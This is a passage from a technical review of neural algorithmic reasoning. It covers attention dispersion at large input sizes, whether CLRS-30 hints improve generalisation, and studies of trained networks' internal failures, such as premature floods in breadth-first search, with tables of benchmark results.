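For a weight of 0.9, the required margin at temperature 1 is 4.9 among 16 items, 6.3 among 64 and 9.1 among 1,024. The margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of items, but a network trained on at most 16 items gains little from a margin much above 5. The formula assumes that all competitors have the same score. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) derives thresholds for competitors that form clusters with correlated scores.

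Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that training can't prevent dispersion as long as the scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $\delta$, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \ \le\ \alpha_i \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

so all the weights shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. They also show that such limits exist in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and attention over the whole input.

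The theorem applies once the input is sufficiently large, and measurements suggest that this size is not far beyond practical use. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the highest and lowest scores within an attention head differed by 5.69 on average when the model read about 4,000 tokens of code. With that spread at temperature 1, no single token can get more than about 7% of the weight. Some heads had a spread of almost 15, which is enough to concentrate the weight on one token at that length.

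### Maximum retrieval

To measure the effect on accuracy, Veličković and colleagues used the maximum retrieval task. Each item in a set has one of ten classes and a priority between 0 and 1, and the network has to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained a network with a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. The second row of the table shows the same trained networks with an adjusted temperature. All values are percentages averaged over ten seeds.

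| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

At the largest size, the ordinary network was only slightly better than guessing among ten classes. The adaptive method measures how widely the weights are spread and lowers the temperature when they are too even. The improvement was statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but never exceeded four points.

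Setting the temperature to zero would eliminate dispersion, since all the weight would go to the item with the highest score. Veličković and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. With a moderate temperature, the right item can still contribute to the output when it has the second-highest score.

Larger sets also make maximum retrieval harder because their highest priorities are closer together. To test dispersion separately, Mohsenvand used the card game SET, where the gap between the right answer's score and the others doesn't shrink as the table grows. The task is to determine whether two cards on the table form a valid set with a card in hand. A table of 8 cards has 28 pairs, while a table of 364 has 66,066. He set the attention layer's weights by hand to rule out learning errors.

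The layer began to fail at 48 cards with the best temperature for 8 cards, and at 256 with the best temperature for 32. When the temperature was lowered as the logarithm of the number of pairs grew, the layer was right on every deal at every size up to 364 cards. Six layers trained on 8 cards fell to 72.0% accuracy at 364 cards, but the same weights scored 99.8% at zero temperature. Their highest scores were nearly always in the right place, so almost all of the loss came from dispersion.

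Another remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give an item a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used a family of such functions called $\alpha$-entmax. In one member of the family, the weights are

$$p_i = \max(0,\ s_i - \tau)$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that they add up to 1. If the right item leads by 5, it gets the entire weight, however many competitors there are. The opposite error is also possible, since a task may need information from many items and the function may drop too many of them. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each attention head learn how to rescale its scores with the length of the input. On a task that requires looking up stored associations, their model was right 95.3% of the time at about 65,000 tokens after training on 64.

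### Differences too small for the learned scores

According to Mohsenvand, the best published method for maximum retrieval is right on 62.7% of sets with 4,096 items. Sharpening the softmax can't fix all the errors, because it helps only if the right item has the highest score. For n priorities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two highest is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. The network's scores may not be accurate enough to distinguish such close priorities, a problem Mohsenvand calls resolution.

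He trained 20 softmax networks on this task and examined the scores they gave to individual items. Within each class, items with higher priority correctly got higher scores. But each class also had its own fixed offset, and the offsets were between 0.0019 and 0.0060 of the priority range. If one class's offset adds 0.003, for example, an item of that class with priority 0.997 ranks above an item with priority 0.999 from a class with no offset. The top two priorities in a set of 16 items are rarely that close, so training does little to remove the offsets. Among 4,096 items, the offsets are roughly 8 to 25 times as large as the average gap between the top two priorities.

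The offsets explain why zero temperature didn't solve the problem. At 4,096 items, it raised the accuracy of Mohsenvand's softmax networks only from 17.6% to 36.3%. He predicted each network's accuracy at zero temperature from its offsets alone, to within 0.5 points on average. However, his networks scored up to 18.5 points below the published results at some sizes. His results show what caused his own networks' errors, but the published network may have lost accuracy to dispersion and resolution in different proportions.

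A second type of network compared priorities directly. It formed a soft count of the rivals that outrank each item, then used a softmax to favour the item with the lowest count. It scored 42% at 4,096 items, but with the same weights at zero temperature, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. According to Mohsenvand, the network had learned the right comparisons, and its errors came from small differences between classes in the soft counts. These differences have no effect at zero temperature. His cold block uses exact counts from the start of training.

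Resolution also matters for shortest paths. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) found that a network trained on Bellman–Ford typically erred when choosing between two routes of similar length. The network merged messages by taking their maximum, so dispersion wasn't the cause. They suggest that the maximum makes learning harder because only the selected message affects how the weights change. If the network picks the slightly longer route, training gives it no direct information about the better one.

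They proposed replacing the maximum with a softmax at a low temperature of 0.01, so that messages close to the maximum also influence training. On Triplet-GMPNN, the change improved the score on 15 of the 30 CLRS-30 tasks but slightly lowered the average, from 68.0% to 67.3%. A softmax also brings back dispersion, although at this temperature one message among 64 gets 90% of the weight if it exceeds the others by about 0.06.

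### Values outside the trained range

Some inputs produce larger numbers inside the network than any that occurred in training. Mirjanić and colleagues studied this with Bellman–Ford, where the network has to add up the lengths of edges along a route. They used a simplified pointer graph network in which taking the maximum was the only non-linear operation. The error rate for nodes rose steadily as the predicted distance increased from 0.75 to 1.5, and every prediction above 1.5 was wrong.

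Long routes usually have more edges as well as larger total lengths, so either could have caused the errors. To find out which, Mirjanić and colleagues lowered the edge probability from 0.5 to 0.25, which makes routes longer. Accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. They then multiplied all the edge lengths by a constant below 1, which brings the distances back towards the range used in training without changing which route is shortest or how many edges it has. Accuracy returned to its previous level, so the larger distances had caused the drop.

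This problem doesn't necessarily get worse as the number of nodes grows. In the dense random graphs used in the standard test, a larger graph has more shortcuts, so typical distances are shorter. In sparse graphs such as road maps, distances grow with size and can soon exceed those in training.

Mirjanić and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in range by multiplying the carried state by 0.9 at every step. With Triplet-GMPNN, this improved 10 of the 30 tasks but lowered the average from 68.0% to 63.0%. The loss isn't surprising, since shrinking every vector also weakens information the network needs to keep. Rescaling the input is safer when the algorithm allows it, as Mohsenvand did with the general block's edge weights.

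### Errors that build up over steps

A larger input can need many more steps, and each step can add a small error to the carried state. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies any existing error by at most $r$. After $T$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{T-1})$$

If $r$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total error stays bounded. If $r$ is 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If $r$ is 1.05, the bound is about $22\varepsilon$ after 15 steps and $412\varepsilon$ after 63. A network could therefore be reliable on every training graph and still fail on longer runs.

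Mohsenvand measured this build-up on depth-first search. For each node, he subtracted the highest score of any wrong pointer from the score of the correct one. The network gives the right answer when this margin is positive. At depths that occur in training graphs (at most 15 steps from the root), the general block's margin was about 15. Deeper in the search trees of 64-node graphs, it fell to between −0.6 and 4.4. The three versions, trained from different seeds, got 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6% of the pointers right.

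The Bellman–Ford network studied by Mirjanić and colleagues also lost correct answers it had already found, whereas the textbook algorithm keeps a correct pointer once it finds one. Nearly all the nodes whose final pointer was wrong had the right one at an earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it. Accuracy was lower on graphs that needed more steps, and it fell further when the network ran for longer than necessary. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi describe a related fault in breadth-first search, called a premature flood, in which the network marks nodes as reached too early.

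Discarding the carried state removes this source of error, but the network then needs another record of its progress. G-ForgetNet uses its own hint predictions as that record. A wrong prediction can cause errors in later steps, just as a wrong carried state can, which may be why G-ForgetNet did poorly on depth-first search.

Mohsenvand instead replaced the real numbers in the carried state with yes-or-no values, as in the cold block. Small disturbances then no longer accumulate, because a disturbance has no effect unless it is large enough to flip a value. With this change, the margin on depth-first search was 10.0 near the root and still 9.1 at a depth of 63. Rounding alone may not be enough, however, as Mohsenvand reports that Mahdavi and colleagues found no benefit from rounding the carried state to a limited set of values.

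The version with yes-or-no values was exact on 64-node graphs but not on 128-node graphs. It still received the position numbers as part of its state, and at 128 nodes these were 1/128 apart. When Mohsenvand changed the network so that it only compared positions with one another, it was also exact at 128 nodes.

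## Do hints improve accuracy on larger inputs?

Networks trained to predict hints usually do slightly worse on larger inputs than the same networks trained on answers alone. But hints can help with a few tasks in the standard setup, mainly depth-first search and dynamic programming, and one method that uses hints differently raised accuracy a lot. The network that now has the highest average score on CLRS-30 was trained without hints.

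### The case for hints

When Veličković and colleagues released CLRS-30, they considered hints fundamental to progress. Hints help to identify the algorithm when the inputs and answers alone don't, and they supply more examples. A thousand lists of 16 items have a thousand sorted answers, but insertion sort makes 15 insertions in each list, so the hints contain 15,000 examples of a single insertion. The rule for an insertion is the same in a list of any length. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that a network with the correct rule for one step can apply it for more steps than it saw in training.

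Veličković and colleagues saw hints as a compromise between two other approaches. The first trains a separate network for each part of an algorithm and joins the networks by hand. It had given perfect results on larger inputs, but someone has to know how to split the task. The second trains one network on answers alone, which doesn't require that knowledge, but such networks often worked only on inputs like those in training. With hints, a single network still learns the whole task, and its weights can be reused on new tasks that have no hints.

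Someone has to design the hints for each algorithm, though. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) point out in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that the best hints for one architecture may not suit another. Mahdavi and colleagues note that hints may be impossible to collect for problems with no known fast algorithm.

### Hints as extra targets

Mahdavi and colleagues compared three processors with and without hints, and at 64 items all three scored higher without them. The table gives the full results at that size, and its last two columns count the tasks on which each version did better.

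| Processor | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) | Tasks better with hints | Tasks better without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 51.02 | 60.04 | 8 | 22 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.31 | 57.02 | 10 | 20 |
| Graph attention network | 44.69 | 49.53 | 14 | 16 |

In the pointer graph network, hints serve as training targets and also determine which nodes exchange messages. Removing hints still raised the network's average accuracy, even though its nodes then exchanged no messages on tasks with no input graph.

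These hinted networks had trained with teacher forcing half the time, so part of the loss could come from how they used hints. Ibarz and colleagues dropped teacher forcing and changed how predicted hints enter the next step. Earlier networks turned their scores into a definite choice, such as one pointer per node. A small change in the scores usually leaves that choice the same, so training could not use errors at later steps to improve the earlier prediction. Ibarz and colleagues pass on the probabilities instead. If a network gives one node 70% and another 30%, the next step receives both numbers, and training can adjust them. Without this change, accuracy fell on sorting and simple string matching. When Ibarz and colleagues removed their improvements one after another from a network trained on all thirty tasks, restoring teacher forcing caused the largest drop.

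Even after these changes, hints brought no overall gain. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained Triplet-GMPNN on 17 tasks, and it averaged 78.9% with hints and 83.2% without. Three tasks account for the whole gap: heapsort (32.12% with hints and 68.50% without), strongly connected components (38.53% and 57.63%) and binary search (74.60% and 93.21%). Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that predicting hints adds little because the network receives the original input at every step, which helps the final answer more.

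### Hint-ReLIC

The same paper introduces Hint-ReLIC, a way of using hints that does raise accuracy. It relies on algorithms often taking the same next step on many different inputs. Suppose depth-first search, which prefers nodes with smaller position numbers, is about to move from node 2 to node 4. Adding nodes with larger position numbers and connecting them to node 4 doesn't affect that move, so the network's prediction shouldn't change.

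Bevilacqua and colleagues divide the state at step $t$ into a part $X_t^s$ that determines the next step and a part $X_t^c$ that doesn't. If $Y_{t+1}$ is the next hint, then

$$P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s, X_t^c) = P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s)$$

The network has no labels for the two parts. Instead, training pairs each input $x$ with an enlarged version $x'$ that has the same next step. Let $f(x,i)$ be the network's vector for a possible pointer $i$, such as the one from node 4 to node 2. If $i$ is the true pointer, the loss is

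$$-\log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x,i),\, f(x',i)\big)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp \phi\big(f(x,i),\, f(x',j)\big)}$$

where $\phi$ measures how similar two vectors are. The loss is small when the true pointer has similar vectors in both graphs and the wrong pointers have different ones. A further penalty keeps the resulting probabilities similar across versions of the same input. Together these terms replace the usual loss for predicting the next hint.

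Hint-ReLIC averaged 93.0% on the 17 tasks, almost 10 points more than the same network without hints. The enlarged inputs had at most one more node than the largest training input, so the gain didn't come from training on large graphs. Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if irrelevant additions to an input don't change the network's vectors, they don't change its predictions either, though those predictions could still be wrong.

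For sorting, Hint-ReLIC adds items to the end of the list. This preserves the steps of insertion sort but not always those of the other three sorting algorithms. Heapsort still improved more than any other task, to 95.16%, so the original and extended lists don't have to share exactly the same steps for the method to help.

Part of the improvement came from a simpler change. Whenever a hint contains a pointer from A to B, Bevilacqua and colleagues also add one from B to A. With ordinary hint prediction, this alone raised the average from 78.9% to 80.4%. The change also affects the scores usually given for Triplet-GMPNN, which are an average of 80.04% over all thirty tasks and 100% on depth-first search. The paper by Ibarz and colleagues reports 75.98% and 47.79%. The higher scores appear in later comparisons, including the one by Yu and colleagues, where nine of the task scores are identical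 to those obtained with reversed pointers. The perfect score on depth-first search therefore probably depends on the added pointers as well as on the network.

### ForgetNet

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, kept the hints and removed the carried state. Each hint in CLRS-30 contains the algorithm's complete state, so the next hint depends only on the current one. In insertion sort, for example, the current order and the two markers determine the next insertion. A network that also receives its own earlier vectors can learn to rely on details that have no bearing on the next step. ForgetNet therefore computes

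$$h_i^{(t)} = f\big(x^{(t)}, e^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\big)$$

from the encoded input and current hints, without $h^{(t-1)}$. Only the predicted hints pass from one step to the next.

Removing the carried state, as ForgetNet does, raised the score on 23 of the 30 tasks, with gains of 66.79 points on depth-first search, 24.57 on insertion sort and 13.19 on bubble sort. It lowered the score on some others, including Floyd–Warshall. Early in training, the first predicted hint is often wrong. The second step then starts from a wrong state but has the true second hint as its target, so the network trains on an incorrect example of the algorithm's step. These errors build up, and Bohde and colleagues found that ForgetNet's extra training loss was mainly in the later steps. Without a carried state, it is also harder for corrections to reach the early steps.

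The second version, G-ForgetNet, restores the carried state through a learned gate and adds a penalty for leaving the gate open. The network can use the carried state while its hint predictions are poor and rely less on it later. Both models in the ForgetNet comparison used hints, so the comparison shows that hints can be a better memory than the carried state, but not that training with hints works better than training without them. On the 17 tasks that Bevilacqua and colleagues used, G-ForgetNet averages 87.6%, higher than Triplet-GMPNN without hints but lower than Hint-ReLIC.

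### Training on answers alone

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that the usual comparison puts networks without hints at a disadvantage. A hinted network decodes its state after every step and encodes it again for the next, which works like an extra round of message passing. Removing the hints normally removes this computation too, but they kept it. Their network produces a soft yes-or-no value for every pair of nodes and feeds it into the next step, without being trained to match any targets for these values. They also removed the position numbers from tasks whose answers don't depend on them.

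These changes raised the average accuracy without hints on the 17 tasks from 83.2% to 89.0%. The network scored higher than the baseline with hints on 14 of 18 tasks (the 17 plus depth-first search).

They then added a loss based on pairs of inputs, which doesn't need recorded steps. The lists [5, 2, 4] and [9, 1, 3] have their items in the same relative order, so any sorting method that works by comparing items takes the same steps on both. The loss trains the network to give corresponding items similar vectors at every step. The score on sorting rose from 90.67% to 98.74%, but the score on minimum spanning trees hardly changed. Useful pairs are harder to construct for other tasks. In shortest-path problems, for example, rescaling all the edge lengths leaves the steps unchanged, but the network's normalisation already removes most of that difference.

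All four methods in the next table use Triplet-GMPNN. The last column includes the loss on pairs where Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied it. Values are percentages at 64 items.

| Task | Hints as targets | No hints, standard | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 98.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
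| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 87.1 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Articulation points | 88.9 | 82.0 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Mean of 17 tasks | 78.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 91.0 |

Hint-ReLIC leads by two percentage points, almost entirely because of Floyd–Warshall. Without hints, the four sorting tasks have the same inputs and answers, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use one network's score for all four. If sorting counts only once, Hint-ReLIC's lead grows to 3.5 points, with 92.9% against 89.4%.

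### FloydNet and the general block

In 2023, Triplet-GMPNN was still more accurate with the best use of hints than with the best training without them. This is no longer true of the leading networks. Mohsenvand's general block averages 97.04% without hints, while FloydNet averages 96.64% with hints on ten tasks and 94.81% without any.

On nine tasks, Yu and colleagues ran out of memory when training FloydNet with hints. On the other 21, it averaged 87.9% with hints and 93.1% without. It did better without hints on 11 of these tasks, worse on 8, and the same on 2. The difference was more than five points on these tasks:

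| Task | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.00 | 75.10 |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.70 | 86.10 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.87 | 74.50 |
| Matrix chain order | 91.50 | 85.15 |
| Maximum subarray | 86.20 | 80.57 |
| Graham scan | 88.80 | 99.63 |
| Segment intersection | 79.10 | 99.90 |
| Quickselect | 52.60 | 80.33 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.20 | 96.20 |
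| Binary search | 24.70 | 94.47 |

The first five tasks account for nearly all of the difference between 94.81% and 96.64%. The losses on the last five are harder to interpret because the hinted networks had fewer layers, and Yu and colleagues warn against treating these losses as a general disadvantage of hints.

However, smaller networks also usually did worse with hints. Yu and colleagues list scores for the three SALSA-CLRS networks on four tasks with 160-node graphs. The versions with hints scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On Dijkstra's algorithm, the recurrent network RecGNN scored 76.0% without hints and 25.0% with them.

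### Why hints can lower accuracy

Hints can make a network follow a sequential procedure when it could solve the task in parallel. Binary search is probably the clearest case. The textbook method finds the middle of the remaining range, compares it with the target, and repeats this on one half. A network that handles all items at once can compare every item with the target in a single step. To follow the hints, it must also locate the middle item each time, which isn't necessary for finding the answer. Going from 16 to 64 items adds only about two steps, so errors accumulating over a longer run can hardly explain the low scores.

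Rodionov and Prokhorenkova observed this difference in networks trained on insertion sort. After each step on lists of 64 items, they checked how many pointers already matched the network's final answer. Without hints, almost all the pointers matched after the first few steps, whereas with hints the predicted pointers changed gradually, roughly in the order the algorithm changes them.

Training on hints can also interfere with training on the answer, since both losses determine the same weights. In the insertion-sort experiment, the hinted network's intermediate predictions were poorly related to its final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that the network may be learning the hints as a separate task, in which case part of its capacity does not help it produce the answer.

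When Ibarz and colleagues trained one network on all thirty tasks, they saw further evidence that the balance between the hint and answer losses matters. To save memory, they cut the trajectories into segments of 16 steps. The answer contributes to the loss only in the segment where a run ends. Bubble sort makes 120 comparisons on 16 items, so most segments of such a run train the network on hints alone. Average accuracy improved significantly, and only Bellman–Ford got worse. Long runs now gave the answer less weight, so giving it more isn't necessarily better. The shorter segments also stop corrections from passing back through more than 16 steps, which could have helped too.

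A third problem is that wrong hint predictions compound. At 64 items, bubble sort makes 2,016 comparisons. If a network got one step in a thousand wrong and never recovered, it would complete 89% of runs correctly at 16 items but only 13% at 64. However, Triplet-GMPNN with hints scored 79.87% on bubble sort and 75.28% on insertion sort, which takes only 63 steps at that size, so its answers can't have depended heavily on a long chain of correct hints. The risk of compounding errors is greater in a network like ForgetNet, which has no memory besides the hints.

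### Where hints help, and the number of steps

Hints show how many steps an algorithm takes, and running a network for that many steps can help it even if it never trains on the hints' content. Mahdavi and colleagues ran their networks this way even when training without hints, and the standard no-hint version of Triplet-GMPNN does the same. That version scored between 68.50% and 81.32% on the four sorting tasks, even though all four have the same inputs and answers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova attribute this spread to the algorithms' different step counts.

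They tested the effect in their own network by changing only the number of steps. Sorting accuracy was 90.67% with the step count of insertion sort, 90.97% with that of bubble sort, 91.05% with that of quicksort and 89.66% with that of heapsort. The standard errors were around 8 points, so there is no sign of an effect. In their main experiments, the number of steps was the number of items for lists and five times the number of nodes for graphs, which can be calculated without running the reference algorithm on a test input.

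Depth-first search is more sensitive to the number of steps. With hints, FloydNet runs its layers once for every step of the algorithm, so it runs longer on larger graphs. Without hints, it passes through a fixed number of layers once. Removing the hints therefore takes away their content and also changes the number of steps, and accuracy drops from 100% to 75.10%. More passes also improved the general block, which has no hints either. But more steps aren't always enough, since Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network ran for 320 steps on graphs of 64 nodes and scored only 34.52%. Hints aren't necessary for an exact solution, since the cold block learned depth-first search from answers alone.

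The content of the hints probably matters more in dynamic programming. The answer for matrix chain order shows where to split the chain, and the hints add the costs that make one split better than another. FloydNet gained between 5 and 10 points from hints on all three dynamic programming tasks and on maximum subarray, whose textbook solution also builds on results computed earlier. A different network can make up for missing hints. Without them, the general block does about as well as FloydNet with hints on optimal binary search trees, and better on matrix chain order and maximum subarray.

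Networks that keep only discrete states may depend more on hints. According to Mohsenvand, one such network, which normally learns its states from hints, gets 79% of nodes right on breadth-first search in 64-node graphs when trained without them. Triplet-GMPNN, also trained without hints, gets 99.89% on the same task.

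## Does a network that fits its hints execute the algorithm?

A network that fits its hints does not necessarily execute the algorithm. It can reproduce every hint in training and still fail on a deeper graph. A network can also produce sorted lists while predicting most of its hints badly. Studies of the insides of trained networks mostly cover insertion sort, breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, so it is unclear how common either failure is on other tasks.

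### Sorted lists with poor hints

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded the hint loss and the output loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss barely fell. The accuracy of one representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps of a 16-item sort.

They then applied the output decoder after every step, instead of only at the end, to see how early the network had its answer. Of 64 lists of 16 items, the decoded list was sorted for 5 at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished 5 of the 64 at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. It can finish before the last insertion only if the last element is the largest, which happens for about one list in 16.

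A network can be this fast because it can process all the items at once. To find its predecessor, each node only has to identify the largest element smaller than its own.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this pattern "rush-to-output" and interpret it as a shortcut. They caution that they used the decoder at steps where it doesn't normally operate, and that a sorted list at step 4 doesn't show which sorting procedure the network uses or that the network stops computing there.

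The experiment also used only lists of 16 items, so it can't show whether the early answers cause errors on longer lists. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, a tenth of what the original baselines used, and the hint loss might have fallen with more training. In the insertion-sort experiment by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, a network trained on hints did change its predicted pointers roughly in the algorithm's order. So a network trained on hints can learn to sort without learning the hints, but not every such network does.

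### Perfect hints and a failed search

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found the opposite problem in breadth-first search. The hint at each step is the set of nodes the search has reached so far, which grows outwards from the source by one edge per step. In a premature flood, the network matches the search exactly for a while, then marks many distant nodes as reached before the search reaches them.

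Six of their 23 networks failed on long chains of dense groups, and all six failed in this way. The longest chains have 64 groups of 16 nodes. The nodes in each group are all connected to one another, and two edges join each group to the next. The farthest node is 77 steps from the source on average. On these chains, the six networks' timing was accurate only up to 5 to 25 steps from the source, depending on the network. They declared between 22% and 92% of all nodes reached too early, and none too late.

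The six networks' perfect hints in training didn't rule this out, because few training graphs require a long search. In 99% of the training graphs, every node is within five steps of the source. Of the 61,200 nodes in the training set, only 156 are still unreached after step five. From then on, the correct hint is almost always that every node has been reached. Since no node is more than eight steps from the source, a network that marks every node as reached at step 10 makes no error in training by doing so.

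The benchmark's test graphs don't expose this failure well either, because none of the sets combines long searches with many neighbours per node. In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's sample of the 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs, nodes average about 14 neighbours, but the search takes only about four steps. The search takes about 17 steps on the 800-node Delaunay graphs, but their nodes average only about six neighbours.

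### What sets off a flood

Depth alone does not cause the failures. All 23 networks solved mazes in which the farthest node was about 400 steps away on average and nodes had only about two neighbours each. The six failing networks were also exact on chains of 64 groups when each group had four or eight nodes instead of 16.

The network receives each node's number of neighbours, divided by eight, as an input, though breadth-first search doesn't need it. In the training graphs, 99% of nodes have a value of at most 1.38, and the largest value is 1.88. Every node in the chains of 16-node groups has a value at least that large.

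To test whether this input was responsible, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set it to 1.0 for every node at test time, without changing the weights. All six failing networks became exact. They then set it to 1.9 on the unchanged mazes, and all six networks flooded. Higher values also made the networks flood sooner. On the chains, one network flooded after 48 steps at a value of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0.

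A further experiment located the flood in the carried state. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset this state to zero every four steps but kept the network's separate record of the nodes it had declared reached. This repaired five of the six networks. The sixth flooded by step five, at about the time of the first reset. The reset didn't harm the networks that already worked, so they didn't need a long memory in the carried state.

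Removing the neighbour count as an input doesn't prevent failure in every design. The original network averages the vectors of a node's neighbours. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the neighbour count and summed the vectors instead, 15 of 23 networks failed on the deep chains, whereas none failed with averaging. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it can also leave the range seen in training. Some of these networks flooded, while others stalled and marked nodes as reached too late or not at all. Scaling the sums back to the training range repaired many of the networks but not all, so range is only part of the explanation.

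### Counting or drifting

If the network starts declaring everything reached after a certain number of steps, it could be counting steps. The rule "declare everything reached after step 10" never fails on the training graphs. Alternatively, an unusually large input could push the carried state a little further at each step until it crosses the threshold for "reached".

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi distinguished these explanations by starting each run with the neighbour count set to a typical value, 1.0, and later switching to the true value. If the state counts steps, the early steps move it closer to the flood whatever the input. If the state drifts only under large inputs, the early steps don't move it closer, and the flood is delayed by exactly the number of early steps.

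The table shows the step at which the flood begins for the six failing networks when the first 32 steps used the typical value. Each number is a median over 20 graphs.

| Network (seed) | True input throughout | After 32 typical steps | Predicted by drift | Predicted by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| 0 | 10 | 38 | 42 | 33 |
| 13 | 16 | 40 | 48 | 33 |
| 22 | 23 | 50 | 55 | 33 |
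| 16 | 24.5 | 53 | 56.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 42 | 70.5 | 74 | 42 |

To combine the results for different switching times, they placed each flood on a scale from 0 (exactly what drift predicts) to 1 (exactly what counting predicts). Before looking at the results, they had decided to classify a network as counting if its median was at least 0.75 and as drifting if it was at most 0.25. Of the six networks, none counted, three drifted, and three fell in between, with medians from 0.27 to 0.40. A second test, which started new runs from states taken out of earlier ones, put each network in the same class as the first test had.

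The scores of nodes that the search had not yet reached are also evidence of drift. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi gave the networks the correct record of reached nodes at every step, so earlier mistakes could not spread. The scores of the distant nodes still climbed towards "reached" when the neighbour count was large, and climbed at most a fifth as much when it was typical. In the three intermediate networks, typical steps also moved the state forward, but more slowly. Nobody has identified which part of the state moves.

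### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

The network in these experiments was custom-built, so its neighbour-count input could have been a weakness that other networks don't share. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore also trained GIN, PGN and RecGNN using the code and hints from SALSA-CLRS. These networks don't receive the neighbour count as an input, and their maximum aggregation doesn't grow with the number of neighbours.

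Some networks flooded even though they had less than 1% of nodes early and less than 1% late on 16-node graphs. Among the copies that met both limits, 3 of 7 GINs, 1 of 10 PGNs and none of 8 RecGNNs flooded. Meeting these limits is a looser requirement than reproducing every hint, so the networks that flooded may have started with small errors.

The number of neighbours made little difference here, since each of the four networks began to flood at nearly the same step on the sparse mazes as on the dense chains. The typical steps were 18, 39 and 94 for the three copies of GIN and 28 for PGN. One would expect a fixed step if the networks were counting, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not examine what these networks' states contain.

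Such a flood can appear only if the search runs long enough. On the benchmark's Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes, where the search takes about 23 steps, the copy of GIN that floods at step 18 did so in 199 of the 200 graphs tested. No other unmodified copy flooded on the benchmark's own test sets examined. Most of those searches end before step 18, so a later flood could not have appeared in them.

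Correct hints did not guarantee correct answers in these networks either. Nine of the ten copies of PGN tracked the reached nodes almost perfectly on the deepest chains. But PGN predicts its final pointers with a separate decoder, and on average only 34% of those pointers were right. Always pointing to the neighbour with the smallest position number would have scored 19%. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not study the reason.

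### Which remedies worked

The next table compares remedies for the custom-built network. A copy counts as failing if it makes any error on the two deepest sets of chains. The last column gives node accuracy on random graphs with 800 nodes, where the search is short but nodes have many neighbours.

| Change | Failing copies (of 23) | Node accuracy, 800-node random graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 58.1 |
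| Neighbour count fixed at 1.0 at test time | 0 | 100.0 |
| Neighbour count removed before training | 0 | 100.0 |
| 200 dense graphs added to training | 0 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 long, sparse grids added to training | 1 | 44.1 |
| No error signal between steps | 0 | 77.1 |
| No carried state | 0 | 69.0 |
| Random starting states | 1 | 53.8 |
| Progressive loss | 5 | 61.5 |

Only the first three changes fixed both problems. All three deal with large neighbour counts, either by keeping them away from the network or by including them in training. Training on the long grids wasn't enough because, although it included searches of up to 26 steps, the grids' nodes have at most four neighbours. Training on a set of 2,000 dense graphs no deeper than the original training graphs removed all the floods.

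The 200 dense graphs added in the table have 128 nodes each, which is eight times the original size limit but only an eighth of the size of the largest test graphs. The improvement they bring therefore doesn't quite show that training on small inputs is enough. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that these graphs restored accuracy even at neighbour counts about twice the highest they contained, so covering the range of the input doesn't fully explain why they help.

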